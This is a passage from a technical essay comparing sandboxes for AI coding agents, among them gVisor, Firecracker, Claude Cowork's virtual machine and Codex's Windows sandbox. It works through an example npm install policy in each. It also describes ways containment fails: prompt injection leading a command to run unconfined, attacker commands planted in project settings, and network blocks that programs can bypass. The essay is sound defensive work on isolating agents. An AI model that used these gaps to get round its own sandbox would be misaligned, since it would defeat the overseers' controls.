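In Docker, the example policy looks like this:

```
docker network create --internal --subnet 172.30.0.0/24 npm-only

options=(
  --runtime=runsc             # let gVisor answer the system calls

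  # Write only in the project folder, and read no SSH keys
  --volume /home/ana/shop:/home/ana/shop
  --workdir /home/ana/shop
  --user 1000:1000            # create files as Ana, not as root

  # Use no network except the egress proxy
  --network npm-only
  --env HTTPS_PROXY=http://172.30.0.2:8080
)
docker run --rm "${options[@]}" node npm install
```

The container includes only the project folder from Ana's disk, so the SSH keys are absent. npm writes its cache to the container's own files, which Docker deletes afterwards. The `npm-only` network has no route to the internet. The egress proxy, which checks the registry's name as before, runs in a second container at 172.30.0.2 that also has an outside connection.

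Only the `--runtime` line concerns gVisor. If Ana deletes it, Docker still applies every file and network rule, but npm's system calls go to the host kernel. Conversely, the test command `runsc do` runs a program under gVisor but gives it read access to the host's entire disk, so a package could read the SSH keys without exploiting a vulnerability. gVisor protects the host kernel, and the container's configuration determines which of Ana's files and connections the agent gets.

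The same division applies in Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. In a manifest from *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), the line `runtimeClassName: gvisor` selects the runtime. Separate policies govern the network. Podala Narasimha notes that standard policies work with numeric addresses, so a rule that identifies the registry by name needs an add-on such as Cilium.

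A deployment that omits the `--runtime` line runs without gVisor's isolation, and nothing visibly breaks because the rules don't depend on gVisor. One way to check for gVisor is to run `dmesg`, which prints the kernel's log. Under gVisor, the log is fictitious and begins with "Starting gVisor...".

gVisor also needs administrator rights to set up its network stack, although it gives them up before any untrusted code runs. Without a network, an ordinary user can start it. This requirement makes gVisor harder than bubblewrap to bundle with an agent for a developer's laptop, and it runs only on Linux.

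### What gVisor slows down

gVisor doesn't slow down computation, because a program's instructions run directly on the processor. It slows a program down when the program makes a system call, for example to open a file or a network connection. gVisor's *Performance Guide* explains this well, but most of its charts use data from the abandoned ptrace platform on an old version of Debian.

Three outside papers have more useful figures. *Nanvix* (2026) presents an operating system for short cloud jobs and compares it with gVisor. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes agents that run under gVisor in healthcare. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) presents Edera's competing product.

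| Task | Cost under gVisor | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a job for the first time | 161 ms at the median and 1,186 ms at the 99th percentile, against 3 ms and 19 ms for a plain process | *Nanvix* |
| Opening a TCP connection | 2 to 5 ms extra | *Caging the Agents* |
| Compiling the Linux kernel | About 1.7 to 2.6 times as long as in Docker | *Goldilocks Isolation* |

The compilation figure is a range because *Goldilocks Isolation* reports only that Edera was 59% faster than gVisor and 5% slower than Docker, and "59% faster" has two common meanings. Edera had an interest in the result, but even the lower figure is a large slowdown. The extra connection time matters much less because the healthcare agents wait half a second to three seconds for each reply from the model.

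None of these papers timed `npm install`, which probably behaves more like the compilation than the other two tasks because it writes thousands of small files. Google Cloud lists builds from source and Node.js programs with many imports among the workloads that depend heavily on file access. In gVisor's own tests, letting the Sentry open files directly cut the running time of realistic workloads by 12%.

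Writes to the project folder are particularly slow because Ana's editor can change files there while npm runs, so gVisor keeps checking its records against the real disk. Setting `--file-access-mounts=exclusive` removes most of those checks, but according to gVisor's documentation, data can be corrupted if another program changes the files. An agent that works on a private copy of the project could use this option safely.

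Memory and network traffic add overhead too. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) found that programs allocate memory more slowly under gVisor, which has to map each page twice, from the program to the Sentry and from the Sentry to the host. According to a reply in *Questions about gVisor's performance*, Redis, the database that ran at full speed under Sandlock, is one of gVisor's worst cases because it spends nearly all its time on network traffic.

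gVisor benchmarks are easy to get wrong. In August 2026, a user reported in *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results* that a disk test ran five to six times faster under gVisor than in an ordinary container. The test requested direct disk access, which is supposed to skip the file cache. A sandbox cannot speed up a disk, so gVisor was probably still using a cache.

### Programs that notice the difference

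The Sentry never forwards a program's system calls to the host, so the program can use only the Linux features that gVisor's developers have reimplemented. The Sentry fully or partly supports 274 of the 350 system calls that gVisor's reference table lists for ordinary PCs. Many of the other 76 are alternatives to calls it does support. The Sentry supports io_uring only in part, but most language runtimes fall back to older calls for reading and writing files.

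Wang and Zheng say that gVisor causes compatibility problems for build tools with subtle dependencies on system calls, though they do not name any tools. The risk is greatest for tools that assume a call behaves exactly as it does on Linux, or that need specialised device commands, most of which gVisor's developers deliberately omit. A build script that chooses features by kernel version could also choose the wrong ones, since Andronchik and Lokhmakov's sandbox reported version 4.19, which dates from 2018.

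Common agent tools seem to work under gVisor. Its compatibility list includes Claude Code, tested up to version 2.1.220, and the developers say problems are rare. They also call the list a best effort, so a team with an unusual build should test it under gVisor before relying on it.

### Agents that run in gVisor

Claude runs code in claude.ai inside a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, not on the user's computer, and the files last only for the session. The boundary therefore protects Anthropic's machines and keeps customers apart, which is harder than confining one developer's agent because any customer might be an attacker. Anthropic's engineers focused their security review on the newer software they had built around gVisor. They report that gVisor has been dependable, whereas a proxy they wrote themselves failed in the Cowork attack. This is a report from a gVisor user rather than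 a test, but that user is a company attackers have an obvious reason to target.

Google uses gVisor in Cloud Run, which runs customers' containers, and in GKE, its managed Kubernetes service. InfoQ (2026) reports that gVisor also secures Gemini, Google's AI model. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, runs customers' applications in gVisor.

Kubernetes was designed mainly for services that run many identical copies, but an agent needs a single workspace that keeps its files and may sit idle for hours. The Agent Sandbox project, under a Kubernetes working group called SIG Apps, adds a type of object for such workspaces and can shut down an idle one and resume it later. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* describes the project as an orchestrator that manages sandboxes but leaves the isolation to a runtime such as gVisor or Kata Containers. Kata Containers puts each workspace in a small virtual machine.

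According to Kubernetes (2026), starting a new workspace adds about a second, enough to interrupt a conversation with an agent. Agent Sandbox can therefore keep a pool of workspaces already running. Google made its managed version generally available in May 2026. Royal and Hockin (2026), in *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone*, report that a cluster can hand out 300 sandboxes per second, 90% of them within 200 milliseconds. These figures measure how fast Google can assign a sandbox from the pool, so they don't contradict the slower start-up times in *Nanvix*. To get this speed, an operator has to keep unused sandboxes ready.

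Agent Sandbox is still changing quickly. *Agent Sandbox updates* (Kuo, 2026) announced version 0.4.3 on May 1, less than three months after announcing 0.1.1. Royal and Hockin call Agent Sandbox's programming interface stable, but Podala Narasimha's October manifest still uses a version labelled `v1alpha1`, which in Kubernetes means the interface may change without notice. The manifest may be behind the latest release.

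### How far Google is committed

The best evidence that Google will keep gVisor is that Google depends on it. If Google stopped repairing the Sentry, it would expose Cloud Run, GKE and its own AI products to hostile code from customers. Agents have also become central to how the developers present gVisor, whose home page is now *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*. Apple similarly depends on Seatbelt, but Google also documents gVisor for outsiders and encourages them to use it.

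That dependence protects some parts of gVisor better than others. When Bogomolov announced systrap in April 2023, he asked users to try it and report problems, and said it would replace ptrace as the default by September. Most users could use either one. The developers have since stopped supporting ptrace and expect to delete it. They gave notice, offered a replacement and still ask anyone who depends on ptrace to contact them, so the change is gentler than Apple's removal of the named profiles. But they have not promised to keep ptrace for any user whose machines work only with it.

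Google also promises more to its customers than to people who run gVisor on their own machines. On GKE, Google Cloud commits to upgrading and patching the Agent Sandbox controller. People who run gVisor themselves get frequent rolling releases, a published security policy and public mailing lists, but have to install each release. Google promises even less for Agent Substrate, a newer project that moves idle agents on and off shared machines. According to its README, it is not an officially supported Google product, and its bugs do not qualify for Google's open-source reward programme.

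gVisor has a governance document and accepts outside contributions. It also has at least one large user with the skill to work on the code. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, described in gVisor (2021) how its engineers profiled and tuned gVisor for their own services, and it has helped to develop a fuzzer for the Sentry.

If Google stopped maintaining gVisor, the open-source licence would let others continue from a copy of the code. An existing Sentry would probably keep running on new versions of Linux for years, because it makes only a few host calls and Torvalds's rule against breaking user programs covers them. But somebody would have to fix its flaws and write Go versions of new Linux features as programs needed them. Ant Group or a cloud provider could pay for that work, but most companies that sell agents could not.

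Changing the runtime would be easier for them because gVisor follows the standard interface for container runtimes, and the file and network rules are outside it. A team could replace `gvisor` with Kata in the Kubernetes manifest and keep most of its policy, but it would need machines that support virtualization and more memory for each agent.

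## Firecracker and other small virtual machines

A virtual machine gives an agent's command its own Linux kernel, and the processor helps isolate that kernel from the host's. Traditional virtual machines are slow to start, but Firecracker, an open-source program from Amazon Web Services (AWS), starts small ones in a fraction of a second. For security, AWS had built Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on request, on traditional virtual machines. According to Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020), customers then wanted faster scaling and shorter delays than those machines allowed, and AWS released Firecracker in November 2018.

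### Opening a file inside a microVM

Modern processors have a separate mode for guests, the systems that run inside virtual machines. In this mode, a guest's programs and its kernel run directly on the processor at nearly full speed. The processor translates every memory address the guest uses through a table that the guest cannot change, so the guest cannot address memory outside its share. When the guest does something the hardware cannot complete alone, such as signalling a virtual disk, the processor pauses the guest and hands control to the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart.

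Linux's hypervisor, KVM, is part of the kernel. KVM manages the guest's processors and memory but leaves most devices to an ordinary program, the virtual machine monitor. Firecracker is such a monitor. It asks KVM for a machine of a certain size, loads a guest kernel into its memory and tells KVM to start it. If an agent then runs `cat README.md` inside:

1. `cat` calls `openat`, and the guest kernel looks up the path in its own folder tree. The host kernel never receives the call.
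2. If the data is not yet in the guest's memory, the guest kernel writes a request for certain disk blocks into memory that Firecracker can also read, and signals the virtual disk.
3. The processor pauses the guest, and KVM notifies Firecracker.
4. Firecracker reads the blocks from a disk image, a file on the host that holds the whole virtual disk, and copies them into the guest's memory.
5. The guest kernel gives the contents to `cat`.

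Firecracker handles storage as numbered blocks and has no information about files or folders. This gives a hostile package little to attack on the host, but it also prevents the host from setting a rule for a single file.

Firecracker gives the guest few devices. The devices listed in its kernel policy include a disk, a network card, a memory balloon (which returns unused memory to the host), a source of random numbers, a serial console and vsock (a direct socket connection to the host). The guest also gets a minimal keyboard controller, used only to shut it down. Firecracker has no screen, sound or USB, each of which would need more code on the host.

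The operator supplies the guest kernel, and the host's safety does not depend on that kernel. If a package exploits the firewall flaws described earlier, it gains administrator access to the microVM but still has to break through KVM or Firecracker to reach the host.

A companion program, the jailer, is a precaution against that second break. It places Firecracker in its own namespaces, caps its resources with control groups and gives up administrator rights before starting it. Firecracker then applies a seccomp filter to each of its threads. Here the Linux primitives from the earlier sections confine the monitor instead of the agent. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) calls the jailer a second line of defence, but reports that an attacker could use a symbolic link to make it overwrite files on the host, a flaw AWS fixed in January 2026. Firecracker's README says that customers can share a host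 safely only if it is well configured.

### What 125 milliseconds measures

*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) presented the design. *Paper Notes* (Lin, 2026) gives the paper's main figures as a start-up time of about 125 milliseconds and about 3 MB of extra memory per machine. In December 2025, Firecracker's home page, *Secure and fast microVMs for serverless computing*, still listed 125 milliseconds, along with less than 5 MiB of extra memory and up to 150 new machines per second on one host.

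These figures cover only part of the startup time and memory use. According to Firecracker's specification, the 125 milliseconds run from the request to start the machine until the guest launches its first program, using a kernel tuned for fast startup. Firecracker itself typically takes another 12 milliseconds to start, and the guest must then start Node.js and npm. The 5 MiB covers only Firecracker's own threads, measured on a virtual machine with two processors and 256 MiB of memory. A thousand such machines would need at most about 5 GiB for Firecracker but up to 250 GiB for the guests.

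Firecracker can start virtual machines much faster than older tools. In jvns.ca's *Firecracker* (2021), a programmer wanted visitors to be able to start a puzzle with one click. A rented virtual machine took about a minute to start. QEMU, a general-purpose virtual machine monitor, took at least 20 seconds, and Firecracker took less than one second.

Snapshots avoid most of the remaining wait. AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control* describes their use in Lambda MicroVMs, a service for running code that users or AI systems write. AWS starts the customer's application once and saves the machine's memory and disk. Every later machine resumes from that copy with the application already running.

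Machines resumed from one snapshot begin with identical memory, including the state of any random number generator. Unless this is corrected, two agents could generate the same secret key. AWS warns customers that applications that generate unique content during start-up may need extra code. Firecracker also has a virtual device that signals to a guest that it has been copied, so the guest's kernel can reseed its random number generator. In June 2026 Firecracker's developers fixed a wrong identifier that had kept guests older than Linux 6.10 from recognising this device correctly.

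### The example policy on a disk image

Firecracker cannot share a folder, so Ana first has to copy her project to a disk image:

```
truncate -s 4G shop.img
mkfs.ext4 -d /home/ana/shop shop.img
```

A configuration file then describes the machine. The names of the network settings match those in a walkthrough at mranv.pages.dev.

```
{
  "boot-source": {
    "kernel_image_path": "vmlinux",
    "boot_args": "reboot=k panic=1 init=/run-npm"
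  },
  "drives": [
    { "drive_id": "system", "path_on_host": "node.img",
      "is_root_device": true,  "is_read_only": true },
    { "drive_id": "shop",   "path_on_host": "shop.img",
      "is_root_device": false, "is_read_only": false }
  ],
  "network-interfaces": [
    { "iface_id": "eth0", "host_dev_name": "tap0" }
  ],
  "machine-config": { "vcpu_count": 2, "mem_size_mib": 2048 }
}
```

The first disk holds Linux and Node.js, and the guest cannot write to it. `/run-npm` stands for a script on that disk. The script mounts the project, keeps npm's cache in memory, sets the proxy address and runs the installation. Neither disk contains the SSH keys.

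The file contains no network rules, so Ana's firewall has to drop everything that arrives at `tap0`, the host's end of the virtual network cable, except connections to the egress proxy. Creating `tap0` and changing the firewall require administrator rights. She could avoid both steps by leaving out the network card and relaying npm's traffic to the proxy over vsock, much as Codex relays traffic over a Unix socket under bubblewrap.

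The policy holds, but only for a copy of the project, so Ana's editor doesn't show the new `node_modules` folder until she copies it back. Mounting `shop.img` on her machine to do this is risky because her host kernel would have to interpret a disk on which a hostile package could have written every byte. It is safer to have the guest send the files out as an archive, and to unpack it inside another sandbox.

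Finer rules are possible only inside the guest. The script could run npm under bubblewrap to keep `.git` read-only, but a package that took over the guest kernel could remove that restriction. To enforce it from outside, Ana would need to put `.git` on a third, read-only disk.

The isolation available to cloud customers is just as coarse. AgentCore Runtime, AWS's service for hosting agents, gives each session its own microVM. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that any code in that microVM can request the agent's cloud credentials from an internal address. A malicious package could not reach another customer's machine, but it could use those credentials to do anything the agent's role permits. Lambda MicroVMs also have open internet access by default, according to AWS's developer guide. To restrict it, a customer has to route the traffic through a private network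 and set the rules there.

### What Amazon has promised

AWS says Lambda handles more than 15 trillion requests a month on Firecracker, and the customers behind those requests share hardware. A serious flaw in Firecracker would threaten one of Amazon's main businesses, so Amazon has as strong a reason to fix it as Google has to fix flaws in gVisor.

Agents have added to that reason. AWS introduced Lambda MicroVMs in five regions in June 2026 and announced five more in August (AWS, 2026). A customer can keep a machine for up to eight hours of running time and suspend it when it is idle. *What you need to know about Lambda MicroVMs* (2026) says that AgentCore Runtime has the same Firecracker boundary but gives customers less control inside it. Prasakis names two hosted services from other companies that run agents' code on Firecracker, E2B and Vercel Sandbox.

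Since August, AgentCore customers have also been able to run agents on larger instances in their own AWS accounts, which suits agents that work for a long time on shared files. AWS's *Runtime Instances and capacity providers* says that the security model differs on these instances. According to InfoQ (2026), AWS presents them as a complement to microVMs and suggests that an agent in a microVM hand long jobs to workers on instances. I don't think AWS is retreating from Firecracker, but customers can no longer tell which isolation boundary an agent has just from knowing that it runs on AgentCore.

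The project also has a written support policy, which Seatbelt's custom profiles never had. Its developers test Firecracker against particular Linux kernels and support each one for at least two years after adding it. They support at least two host and two guest kernel versions at any time, and deprecate the oldest when they add a third.

| Linux kernel | Supported on the host until at least | Supported in the guest until at least |
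|---|---|---|
| 5.10 | January 2024 | January 2024 |
| 6.1 | October 2025 | September 2026 |
| 6.18 | June 2028, by the two-year rule | Not in the April 2026 policy |

Firecracker 1.16, released in June 2026, added Linux 6.18 as a host kernel and still supported 5.10 and 6.1. The guaranteed support periods for both older kernels have ended, so under the policy 5.10 should be the next host kernel to lose support. Operators can plan for this. Firecracker's maintainers also keep deprecated parts of its programming interface working for at least a year.

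Support for each Firecracker release is much shorter. When version 1.14 came out in December 2025, Chalios (2025), a developer at Amazon, marked version 1.12 as out of support. Versions 1.15 and 1.16 followed in March and June. At that pace, a release gets fixes for roughly six months, and products that keep running it after that do not get new ones.

A flaw from April 2026, found by Anthropic, let an administrator inside a guest crash Firecracker and, under further conditions, might have let them run code on the host. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) lists repairs for versions 1.14 and 1.15 but none for 1.13, which was also vulnerable. Anyone still on 1.13 had to upgrade or switch off the optional feature that contained the flaw. The flaw affected only people who ran Firecracker themselves, not AWS services.

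### Why Firecracker needs Linux

Firecracker creates, starts and controls every guest through KVM, a hypervisor that exists only in Linux, and its jailer depends on Linux namespaces, control groups and seccomp. macOS and Windows have hypervisors with different interfaces, so a version for either would need new code for both guest control and the jailer. Amazon has little reason to write that code because it runs Firecracker on Linux servers.

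KVM needs both Linux and access to the processor's virtualization features, which many rented virtual machines do not provide. The automated test report on Chalios's change lists ten types of AWS server, all of them physical machines.

A developer with a Mac or a Windows laptop therefore needs a different virtual machine monitor. The boundary works the same way, but Apple or Microsoft owns the platform.

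### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Anthropic did not expect the office workers who use Claude Cowork to judge shell commands, so it wanted a boundary that did not depend on their approval. According to Anthropic, the first version ran in a full virtual machine, which used Apple's Virtualization framework on macOS and Microsoft's HCS on Windows. The guest has its own Linux kernel and can reach only the folder the user selects and the `.claude` settings folder. The user's login stays in the host's keychain, and the guest receives a single-session token with fewer rights.

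Cowork shares live folders, so its file rules can be finer than Firecracker's. A folder can be read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last setting is useful for an agent that tidies documents. But sharing live folders means the host has to interpret paths again. Anthropic warns that the software must follow symbolic links before it checks whether a path is allowed, or a link inside a shared folder could point outside it.

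In the first version of Cowork, the agent loop, which queries the model and runs its tools, was also inside the virtual machine. Anthropic saw this as a safety advantage because no process outside the machine could let a command run unconfined. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to confine each command, and an injected prompt or a tired user can lead it to run one unconfined.

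When the loop ran inside the virtual machine, Cowork stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop to the host and left code execution in the machine, so Claude can still answer the user and help find the fault. It also moved local add-on tools to the host, partly because some need to reach databases and other programs there.

The machine still confines code that the agent runs, such as a malicious package, so Anthropic says that moving the loop to the host had minimal security impact. But the machine no longer contains mistakes in the loop, and Claude Code has had serious ones. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks that worked before the user had agreed to trust a project. In one, Claude Code read a project's settings at start-up and ran a command that an attacker had put in them. Anthropic fixed all three, but a similar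 mistake in Cowork's loop would now give an attacker the user's rights on the host.

In response to the Cowork upload attack, Anthropic also added a proxy inside the virtual machine that inspects traffic to Anthropic's own service and passes only requests with the current session's token, so an attacker's key no longer works. Because the proxy runs inside the virtual machine, code that gained administrator rights there might be able to bypass it. Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork and says that only two would still work after such a takeover.

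### What Apple supports for virtual machines

Apple documents the Virtualization framework for outside developers and lets them ship products that use it. The developer chooses which folders and network connections the guest can access. Apple does not support custom policies of this kind written as Seatbelt profiles.

In June 2025 Apple also published Containerization, open-source software that uses the framework to run Linux containers on Macs with Apple's own processors. Docker on a Mac normally puts all its containers in one Linux virtual machine, where they share a kernel. Containerization starts a small virtual machine for each container, so a package that takes over one guest kernel does not gain control of the others. Its command-line tool, `container`, accepts a `--volume` option like Docker's, so Ana could share her project folder and leave out her keys. As with Docker and gVisor,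 she would still need an egress proxy to allow connections by the registry's name. CodeRunner, one of the agent sandboxes that Prasakis examined, uses this tool for its interactive sessions.

Prasakis points out, though, that a Linux guest cannot test native Mac applications and lacks some macOS commands. An agent that builds a Mac app has to run on macOS itself, where a custom policy requires Seatbelt.

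### SideKernel and the people who run no sandbox

Prasakis wrote SideKernel, presented in October 2026, to make microVMs easier to use for Mac developers who work with Claude Code. It combines Apple's Virtualization framework with a small Linux kernel from Kata Containers. Typing `sclaude` in a project folder starts a new microVM, shares the folder with it and opens Claude Code inside. A proxy on the host adds the user's credentials to requests sent to the model, so the microVM doesn't have to store them.

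SideKernel cannot express the example policy because its network control is a single switch. Turning it on limits the guest to Anthropic's service, so `npm install` fails, while turning it off lets a malicious package send the project's files anywhere. Docker Sandboxes, a free but closed-source competitor, lets the user allow individual destinations and shows which ones the agent has contacted.

The design came out of the survey mentioned earlier, in which 26 of 68 agent users ran a sandbox. Another seven had stopped using one, and 35 had never tried. The 33 people with experience of sandboxes could name several difficulties:

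| Difficulty | People who named it |
|---|---|
| Setting up tools, settings and logins again | 8 |
| Getting ports and networking to work | 8 |
| Sharing files with the host | 7 |
| Managing several sandboxes | 5 |
| Installing the sandbox | 5 |
| Slowness | 4 |

Most of these problems come from the separate kernel and disk that make a virtual machine's isolation strong. Seatbelt and bubblewrap cause fewer of them because the agent keeps using the developer's own tools and files.

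Most people had never tried a sandbox, but these difficulties were rarely the reason. Of those 35 people, 21 had never considered it, 11 knew of no good option, and only four had looked into it and found it too difficult. An easier microVM would help people who already want one, but a sandbox that the agent's maker turns on by default would probably do more for the rest.

The adoption figure could be too high or too low. A third of the agent users worked in security, so Prasakis expects the real share to be well below 38%. But seven of the people who said they had "never used" a sandbox also said the one built into their agent was sufficient, so some respondents seem to have counted only separate products. The survey had no formal ethics review, and Prasakis calls it informal and its results anecdotal.

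Prasakis then tested five products on 23 features drawn from the survey. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and Microsandbox, SmolVM and Shuru each passed 12. Prasakis chose the features, built one of the products and did the scoring, but set the pass criteria in advance and published them. The tests checked whether a feature existed, not whether an attacker could get past it. SideKernel has had no formal security review.

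## AppContainer and agent containment on Windows

AppContainer, which Microsoft introduced with Windows 8 in 2012, gives a program an identity separate from the user's and lets it access only what that identity has permission to access. Microsoft documents AppContainer for outside developers and treats it as a security boundary, so it looks like a safer foundation for an agent than a Seatbelt profile. OpenAI still rejected it for Codex on Windows and built a sandbox from other Windows mechanisms. Microsoft's own product for agents, Microsoft Execution Containers, uses AppContainer and became generally available in October 2026.

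### How Windows checks access

Windows identifies every user, group and login session by a security identifier (SID). The local administrators group, for example, has the SID `S-1-5-32-544`. Each process has a token, a kernel object that lists the SIDs of its user and that user's groups. Each file has an access control list (ACL), and each entry allows or denies certain rights to one SID.

If an agent runs `type README.md`, the Windows counterpart of `cat`, the kernel compares the two lists:

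1. It takes the SIDs from the process's token.
2. It goes through the file's ACL in order, skipping entries for other SIDs.
3. If an entry denies reading, it refuses the request. Once the entries allow everything the process asked for, it opens the file.
4. If it reaches the end of the list without finding enough permissions, it refuses.

A child process on Windows normally inherits its parent's token, so an agent normally runs with the rights of the user who started it. A Seatbelt profile or a Landlock ruleset is attached to a process, but Windows stores most of its access policy in the access control lists (ACLs) of files on disk. To give an agent different rights from the user's, a harness may therefore have to edit the permissions of thousands of files.

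Windows also gives processes and files an integrity level, such as low, medium or high. A process cannot write to a file with a higher level than its own, even if the ACL allows it. Most files are medium, so a low-integrity process cannot write to them. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, notes that integrity levels are not a security boundary in the strict sense.

### A second identity

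A program in an AppContainer has extra SIDs in its token. One, the package SID, identifies the sandbox, and the rest stand for capabilities, named permissions such as `internetClient`, which allows outgoing internet connections. The kernel checks the ACL for Ana's SIDs as usual and then again for the extra ones, and both checks must succeed. The ACL on Ana's SSH key has an entry for her but none for the package, so npm cannot read the key from inside an AppContainer. System folders have an entry for a group that includes all ordinary AppContainers, so npm can still load Windows' own libraries.

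According to Microsoft's *Win32 app isolation*, such a program also runs at low integrity and cannot inject code into a process at a higher integrity level. A harness can add limits when it starts the program, such as blocking access to the clipboard, which may hold a password recently copied from a password manager.

Like the App Sandbox entitlement on macOS, the `internetClient` capability covers every internet address. But Windows Firewall can apply a rule to a single package SID, so an administrator can narrow one sandbox's access without affecting the rest of the machine. *MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) describes code for such rules in the source of Microsoft Execution Containers.

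### The example policy in an AppContainer

Developers used to create the package identity, grant it access to each folder and start the process in separate steps. Microsoft's *Create Process in Sandbox* documents a function that does all of this in one call, `Experimental_CreateProcessInSandbox`. The caller passes it a name for the sandbox and a compiled specification. Written out as text, the specification for `npm install` looks roughly like this:

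```
version:         0.1.0
app_container:   true          # the rules below depend on this

# Write only in the project folder
fs_read_write:   C:\Users\ana\shop
fs_read_only:    C:\Program Files\nodejs

# Read no SSH keys: neither list includes C:\Users\ana\.ssh

# Use no network except the egress proxy
network_policy:  proxy = http://localhost:8080
```

The file rules work much like Landlock's and have the same drawback. Ana has to add npm's cache to the lists, along with Git, Python and any other tool she keeps in her home folder. She can't allow the whole disk with a single rule for `C:\`, because that rule would cover only the root folder and nothing below it.

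It is less clear whether the network rule works. Microsoft says all the sandbox's outgoing traffic flows through the proxy named in the specification, but doesn't explain what happens if a program ignores proxy settings and opens its own connection. Microsoft also says app containers cannot connect to the local machine, where the egress proxy runs. Windows has a debugging exemption for this, but setting it requires administrator rights. The function may make its own exception for the proxy, though its documentation doesn't mention one.

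If the specification contains a capability that Windows does not recognise, the function fails closed and the process never starts. Mistakes in the harness can still weaken the sandbox. Two sandboxes with the same name share their permissions, so a harness that reuses a name for a second project also gives that project's commands access to `shop`. Unless the harness supplies a fresh set of environment variables, the command inherits the harness's own, which often include access keys.

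A process that is already in an AppContainer cannot call the function, because Microsoft has not finished the threat model for one sandbox inside another. A test runner in the agent's sandbox therefore cannot use the function to add its own limits, although it could do so with Landlock.

### Why OpenAI looked elsewhere

When David Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that users had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or let Codex run everything without restrictions. He considered and rejected three existing mechanisms.

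AppContainer offered strong isolation for apps whose exact needs are known in advance, but Codex runs shells, Git, Python, package managers and whatever other programs the model calls. In the example policy, even one command with a known purpose needed a list of tools.

Part of the difficulty, though, came from OpenAI's requirements. By default, Codex can read files almost anywhere on the disk, while AppContainer requires an explicit grant for each readable folder outside the system folders. Any mechanism that limits reading to a list of approved locations would have created the same work for OpenAI.

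Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with a fresh Windows desktop. Wiesen considered it a much stronger boundary, and it can run almost any software. But Codex has to work on the developer's real files with the developer's own tools, and moving these in and out of the virtual machine would have taken a lot of extra machinery. Windows Home also doesn't include Windows Sandbox.

OpenAI chose ACLs over integrity levels for Codex because an ACL entry can name one sandbox. With integrity levels, Codex could run at low integrity and mark the project folder as low, and Windows would block its writes everywhere else without requiring administrator rights. But the label would also open the folder to every low-integrity process on the machine. If an attacker took over a document viewer that runs at low integrity, the viewer could alter Ana's source code.

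### Write-restricted tokens and an advisory network block

OpenAI's first Codex sandbox for Windows needed no administrator rights. Windows lets a program make up a security identifier (SID) that belongs to no user and put it in access control lists (ACLs). Codex created one called `sandbox-write` and gave it permission to write, run and delete files in the project folder and any other folder the user had configured. It denied the SID write access to `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` inside the project.

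Codex then started each command with a write-restricted token. When a process with such a token tries to write to a file, Windows allows it only if the file's ACL grants write access to both the user and at least one SID on a separate list. Codex's list contained three SIDs: `sandbox-write`, the SID of the current login session, and Everyone, the group that covers all users. If a malicious package tried to plant a command in Ana's PowerShell startup file, Windows would refuse the write because the file's ACL would grant access to Ana but not to any SID on the list.

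The extra check resembles AppContainer's but applies only to writing. Development tools can therefore read the files they need, wherever those are stored, but a malicious package can also read Ana's SSH keys. The write rule has a small gap too. Because the list includes the Everyone group, code inside the sandbox can still write to any folder that all users can write to.

Without administrator rights, Codex could not add rules to Windows Firewall. OpenAI tried to make networked tools fail by changing their surroundings:

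- Environment variables sent web traffic to port 9 on the same machine, a dead end.
- Another variable replaced Git's SSH command with one that fails at once.
- A folder of fake `ssh` and `scp` scripts came before the real programs in the search path.

This kept most ordinary tools offline, so Codex could ask the user before a command went online. But Wiesen calls the block advisory, because a program could ignore the variables and open a connection directly. A malicious package could still have sent Ana's keys to an attacker this way.

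Setting ACLs on a large project could also be slow, and it changed the permissions stored on the developer's disk. To change its policy on macOS, Codex generates a different Seatbelt profile, while on Windows it might have to rewrite the permissions of the whole project.

### Separate accounts and a firewall

Wiesen decided that the weak network block justified an administrator step. Windows Firewall can match traffic by user, program, address or port, but none of these could single out a sandboxed command:

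- The commands still ran as Ana, so a rule for her account would have cut off her browser too.
- A rule for `codex.exe` would not have covered the programs it started.
- A rule for `python.exe` would have blocked every use of Python on the machine.
- A rule for port 443 would have restricted other programs but left other ports open to the sandbox.

The firewall can match an AppContainer's package SID but not the extra SIDs in a restricted token, so when OpenAI rejected AppContainer, it also gave up the most direct way to block one sandbox's traffic.

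Codex now runs its commands under separate user accounts. With the user's consent, a setup program with administrator rights creates two accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, and adds firewall rules that block all outgoing traffic from the offline account. It encrypts the accounts' passwords and stores them where neither account can read them.

By default, one Windows user cannot read another's home folder, so the new accounts could not read Ana's files or many of her tools. The setup program therefore grants these accounts read access to her home folder and to common system and program folders where they lack it. This can take a while, so it continues in the background after the rest of the setup finishes.

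Running a command takes an extra program:

1. `codex.exe`, which runs as Ana, starts `codex-command-runner.exe` under one of the sandbox accounts.
2. The runner makes a write-restricted token from its own token, with the same kinds of SID on the list as before.
3. The runner starts the agent's command with that token.

OpenAI had hoped to avoid the runner, but on Windows a process running as Ana could not reliably start a restricted-token process as another user.

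The new block stops a program that opens its own connections, because the firewall checks which account is sending the traffic. As Wiesen describes the design, though, network access is all or nothing. The offline account cannot reach the package registry, and the firewall rules don't cover the online account. Codex would need an egress proxy and further rules to enforce the example policy.

The setup program opens Ana's home folder to the sandbox accounts, so a package can probably still read her SSH keys too, unless the key files have stricter permissions. Because the sandbox accounts are separate from Ana's, an administrator could easily fix this by denying both of them access to `.ssh`, without affecting her. In the first design, the commands read files as Ana, so any ACL entry that blocked them would have blocked her too.

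### Microsoft Execution Containers

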